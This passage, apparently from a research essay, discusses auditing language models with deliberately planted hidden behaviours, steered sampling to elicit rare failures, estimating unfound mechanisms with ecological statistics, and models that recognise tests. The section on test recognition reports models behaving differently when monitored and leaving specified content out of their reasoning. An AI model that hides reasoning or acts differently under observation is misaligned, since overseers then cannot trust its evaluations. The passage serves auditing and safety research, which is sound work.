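This suggests that varied prompts help, but variety was not the only difference in the comparison. The 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, so the second model could add many queries without using up the auditor's budget. Auditors also neglected the plain tools, never using plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

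The gains also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate compared with using no tool, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

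A tool with a lower overall score can still find things that others miss. With Petri's records, the auditor identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Auditors that read the records also questioned the target about a third as often as those that didn't, and many pursued ideas taken from Petri. So it may be better to run different searches separately and then combine their findings.

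Auditors did not always recognise the failures they reached. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy, an error that a better search would not have corrected.

### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The researchers warn that their targets may be unusually easy to audit. Training on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The main results also come from a single base model.

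That base model had quirks of its own, which the researchers did not remove, so an auditor could report a real fault and get no credit because nobody had planted it.

The researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, which makes successes on those 12 less convincing. For example, access to a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but that target was one of the 12. The user sampling result is better evidence because it involved a behaviour that was not in the development set, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The auditor found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

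Each target has only one planted behaviour, which is the main limitation for testing a search meant to separate causes. An auditor that names the behaviour gets full credit even if it could not tell two mechanisms apart. Also, none of the 13 configurations trains the auditor with an exploration objective.

### Rare cases of a behaviour that somebody has named

Some methods find rare examples efficiently once a person has described what to look for. Li, Johnson and colleagues, for instance, train investigator agents to write prompts that elicit such examples. An auditor with access to the target's output probabilities could instead change how it samples the target's replies.

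For each token, the software calculates two probabilities. The first, p, is the target's ordinary probability. The second, q, is its probability when an added instruction tells it to show the behaviour. The software then samples in proportion to

p^(1 − β) · q^β

where β sets the strength of the change. Suppose the target has two possible ways to begin a reply, one harmless and one that leads to the behaviour. The harmful opening has an ordinary probability of 2%, but 90% with the added instruction. With β = 0.5, the software picks it 30% of the time. To keep the reply realistic, it can exclude any token whose ordinary probability is below some minimum.

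A transcript found this way can help a developer study or repair the failure. The 30% is not an estimate of how often users would see the failure, because the sampling has changed. The method also needs the added instruction, and someone has to think of a behaviour before they can write an instruction for it. An auditor that used the method to look only for dangerous medical advice would have no particular reason to notice hardcoded test answers.

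### An experiment with several planted mechanisms

To find out whether exploration objectives help with unnamed failures, researchers could compare them with the same language model simply told to try varied ideas. The comparison would need targets with several known mechanisms and could run as follows:

1. Plant 12 mechanisms in one model, each in its own adapter, so that switching off an adapter is a known repair. Confirm that switching off each one leaves the other behaviours unchanged.
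2. Make some mechanisms produce similar-looking failures, and make at least one produce failures in many subjects. Otherwise, a search could get the right count just by grouping its findings by topic.
3. Build the failure signal without telling its designers about some of the mechanisms.
4. Give every search the same number of messages to the target and calls to the judge, including those it uses for training.
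5. Rerun the failures with each adapter switched off in turn. Credit the search with a mechanism if switching off that adapter stops the failure.

The model told to vary its ideas should be able to read its earlier attempts, because a novelty reward also relies on a record of past attempts. The other three searches could use rewards for failure alone, for failure and novelty, and for failure with skill labels that a discriminator must guess from the target's replies.

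The mechanisms should differ in how often ordinary sampling triggers them. If all 12 were common, every search might find them all, and the experiment would show no difference between the searches. With 5,000 independent conversations, an auditor has a 99% chance of triggering a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but only a 39% chance for one that occurs once in 10,000.

A search that found 60 failing prompts from eight mechanisms would beat one that found 900 from five. The researchers should separately record whether the auditor described each mechanism correctly, since the *AuditBench* auditors sometimes had the evidence but misread it. They could also give an investigator the name of each behaviour the search missed. If the investigator then elicited it easily, the search had probably not tried prompts aimed at it. Otherwise, the behaviour may be hard to trigger.

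Some failures may still occur with every adapter switched off. These could come from the base model, as in *AuditBench*, so the researchers should report them separately. Each comparison would also need several targets and random seeds, because the results of these searches can vary widely between runs.

### Estimating how many mechanisms remain

Outside such an experiment, an auditor doesn't know how many mechanisms there are to find. Ecologists estimate the number of species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to software testing. The Chao1 estimate of the total is

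S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of species seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If an audit has found 12 mechanisms, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimate is

12 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 16

so about four mechanisms remain.

The formula comes from an inequality. Suppose mechanism i would turn up λᵢ times on average in an audit of this length, and sightings are independent. Its chances of turning up zero times, once and twice are approximately

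e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)

Adding each of these over all the mechanisms gives the expected numbers F₀, F₁ and F₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives F₁² ≤ F₀ × 2F₂, or

F₀ ≥ F₁² / (2F₂)

The auditor replaces F₁ and F₂ with the observed counts. The two sides are equal only if every mechanism is equally common. In practice some are much rarer than others, so 16 is better read as an estimated minimum.

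The estimate is also unstable because there are so few observations. It would have been 20 if one of the two mechanisms seen twice had turned up a third time, and 13.5 if one of the four seen once had turned up again.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one mechanism. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped sampled text items by shared vocabulary. When items had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to be merged, nearly every item formed its own group, and the number of groups appeared unlimited. Lowering the threshold to a quarter gave finite estimates from the same data, such as about 191 groups for one benchmark and 550 for another. An auditor who counts each wording as a separate failure could likewise conclude that a model has unlimited failures, even if a few repairs would stop them all.

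One session may reveal several mechanisms, which can distort a Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding something new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the 100th test enters a rarely used branch, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing divides this number by the 100 tests, giving 10.21, which can't be a probability. Counting the tests that contain at least one of these elements instead gives 3 of the 100 tests, or 3%.

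In experiments on real programs, this correction cut the median error to a fifth. An auditor can make the same correction by counting sessions instead of mechanisms. The stopping rule that Li and colleagues developed for pre-deployment testing also remained valid when a session contained several kinds of failure.

### Why an adaptive search distorts the estimate

All these formulas assume that the chance of seeing each species stays the same throughout. A trained auditor violates this assumption because what it finds changes what it tries next.

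Suppose two auditors find the same 12 mechanisms. The first is rewarded for success, so it repeats whatever works until it has seen every mechanism dozens of times. No mechanism was seen exactly once, so f₁ is zero, Chao1 estimates a total of 12, and the audit looks complete. The second is rewarded for novelty, so it abandons each mechanism after one sighting. No mechanism was seen exactly twice, so the standard Chao1 formula divides by zero. Statisticians then use S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which gives 78. Neither total is a sound basis for estimating how many mechanisms remain, because the reward determined how often each one recurred.

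Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers that save inputs reaching new code and modify them further. In Böhme's first results, the fuzzer AFL had found 4,944 execution paths in an image library after 12 hours, 447 of them once and 70 twice. Chao1 gives a total of about 6,371, so AFL seemed to have found 78% of the paths. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Across six programs, the estimates became more accurate as testing continued, even though AFL kept adapting its inputs.

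*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing substantially understate the chance of a further discovery, because an adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it learns. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed.

In *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), seven estimators often predicted a maximum code coverage that the fuzzer later exceeded. After one day on FFmpeg, a video program, the fuzzer had reached an average of 15,296 blocks of code, and the estimates ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. After a week, it had reached 22,555.

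Liyanage and colleagues also simulated testing with fixed probabilities, and the early estimates were still poor, so adaptation was not the only cause. The estimates became accurate to within about 3% only once testing was well advanced. A short audit with many rare mechanisms could therefore get a misleading estimate even from independent sampling.

One proposed sign that an estimate has become reliable is that f₁ has fallen to equal f₂. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by running fuzzers with and without feedback, and on artificial programs whose true maximum is known. In the example with 12 mechanisms, f₁ is still twice f₂, so the audit would not meet this condition.

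An auditor can restore independence by treating each whole search as one sample. For example, 20 searches might start from the same untrained auditor, with different random seeds and no shared memory. Each search can adapt freely. The auditor then counts how many searches found each mechanism, where f₁ is the number of mechanisms found by exactly one search and f₂ is the number found by exactly two. With 12 mechanisms found and the same values of f₁ and f₂ as before, the formula for this kind of data multiplies the added term by 19/20 and gives an estimated total of 15.8 mechanisms.

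This is less efficient, because the searches will repeat some of each other's work. The estimate also covers only what searches of that kind and length could find. A mechanism that the auditor can't trigger adds nothing to f₁ or f₂, however many searches the auditor runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly says that in security, an estimate of the remaining risk applies to attackers with no more resources or efficiency than the tester.

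### Targets that recognise a test

A target may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a model's final version just before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies the related problem of how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI also found that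 models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

An auditor's search could fill every cell of a grid and still miss failures that occur in ordinary use, if all its conversations look artificial. Suppose a target model shows a failure in 2% of ordinary-looking conversations and never in ones that look like tests. If 950 of an auditor's 1,000 conversations look like tests, only 50 can reveal the failure, and the chance of missing it is 36%. If all 1,000 looked ordinary, the auditor would almost certainly see it.

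Novelty rewards could make this worse by favouring strange prompts, although none of these sources tests that. The auditor can check by comparing the target's behaviour on tasks taken from real use, with permission, and on invented versions of them. If a failure is much more common in the real tasks, the invented ones may contain clues that the target recognises, or may differ in some other way that matters. Removing the suspected clues one at a time would help separate these explanations.

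Checking the target's written reasoning for mentions of a test can also help, but finding none isn't strong evidence that the target has detected no signs of one. In AISI's tests, as 凤凰网科技 describes them, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they did this less reliably over very long texts. The planted-mechanism experiment could include a behaviour that appears only when a conversation contains no signs of a test, to show whether any of the searches can find it and how much realistic material they need.

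### What an audit report should state

Other people can interpret a count of mechanisms only if they know how the auditor obtained it. The table lists the main items to report, with invented entries for the office assistant whose failures were sorted by repair.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Search space | The release version with its usual software, in English conversations of up to 20 messages with documents of up to 50 pages. No images. A fifth of the tasks came from real use. |
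| Objective | Failure score multiplied by the distance from the nearest earlier failure, measured on the assistant's replies. |
| Failure signal | A judge model, with its full instructions attached. Two people read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged replies to estimate its error rates. |
| Budget | Twenty independent searches of 500 conversations each, including those used for training. |
| Grouping rule | Two failures share a mechanism if one repair removes at least 80% of each over 20 reruns, and a random change of the same size does not. |
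| Repairs tried | Passing more pages to the model, removing a direction for false agreement, and removing a direction for praise. One failure survived all three. |

The model version tested matters because a fault can cause harm before the final model exists. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

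If the report gives a coverage percentage, it should include the grid, since the same search can score high on one grid and low on another. If it estimates how many mechanisms remain unfound, it should list how many searches found each known mechanism. A reader who thinks two of the listed mechanisms are really the same can then merge them and recalculate the estimate.
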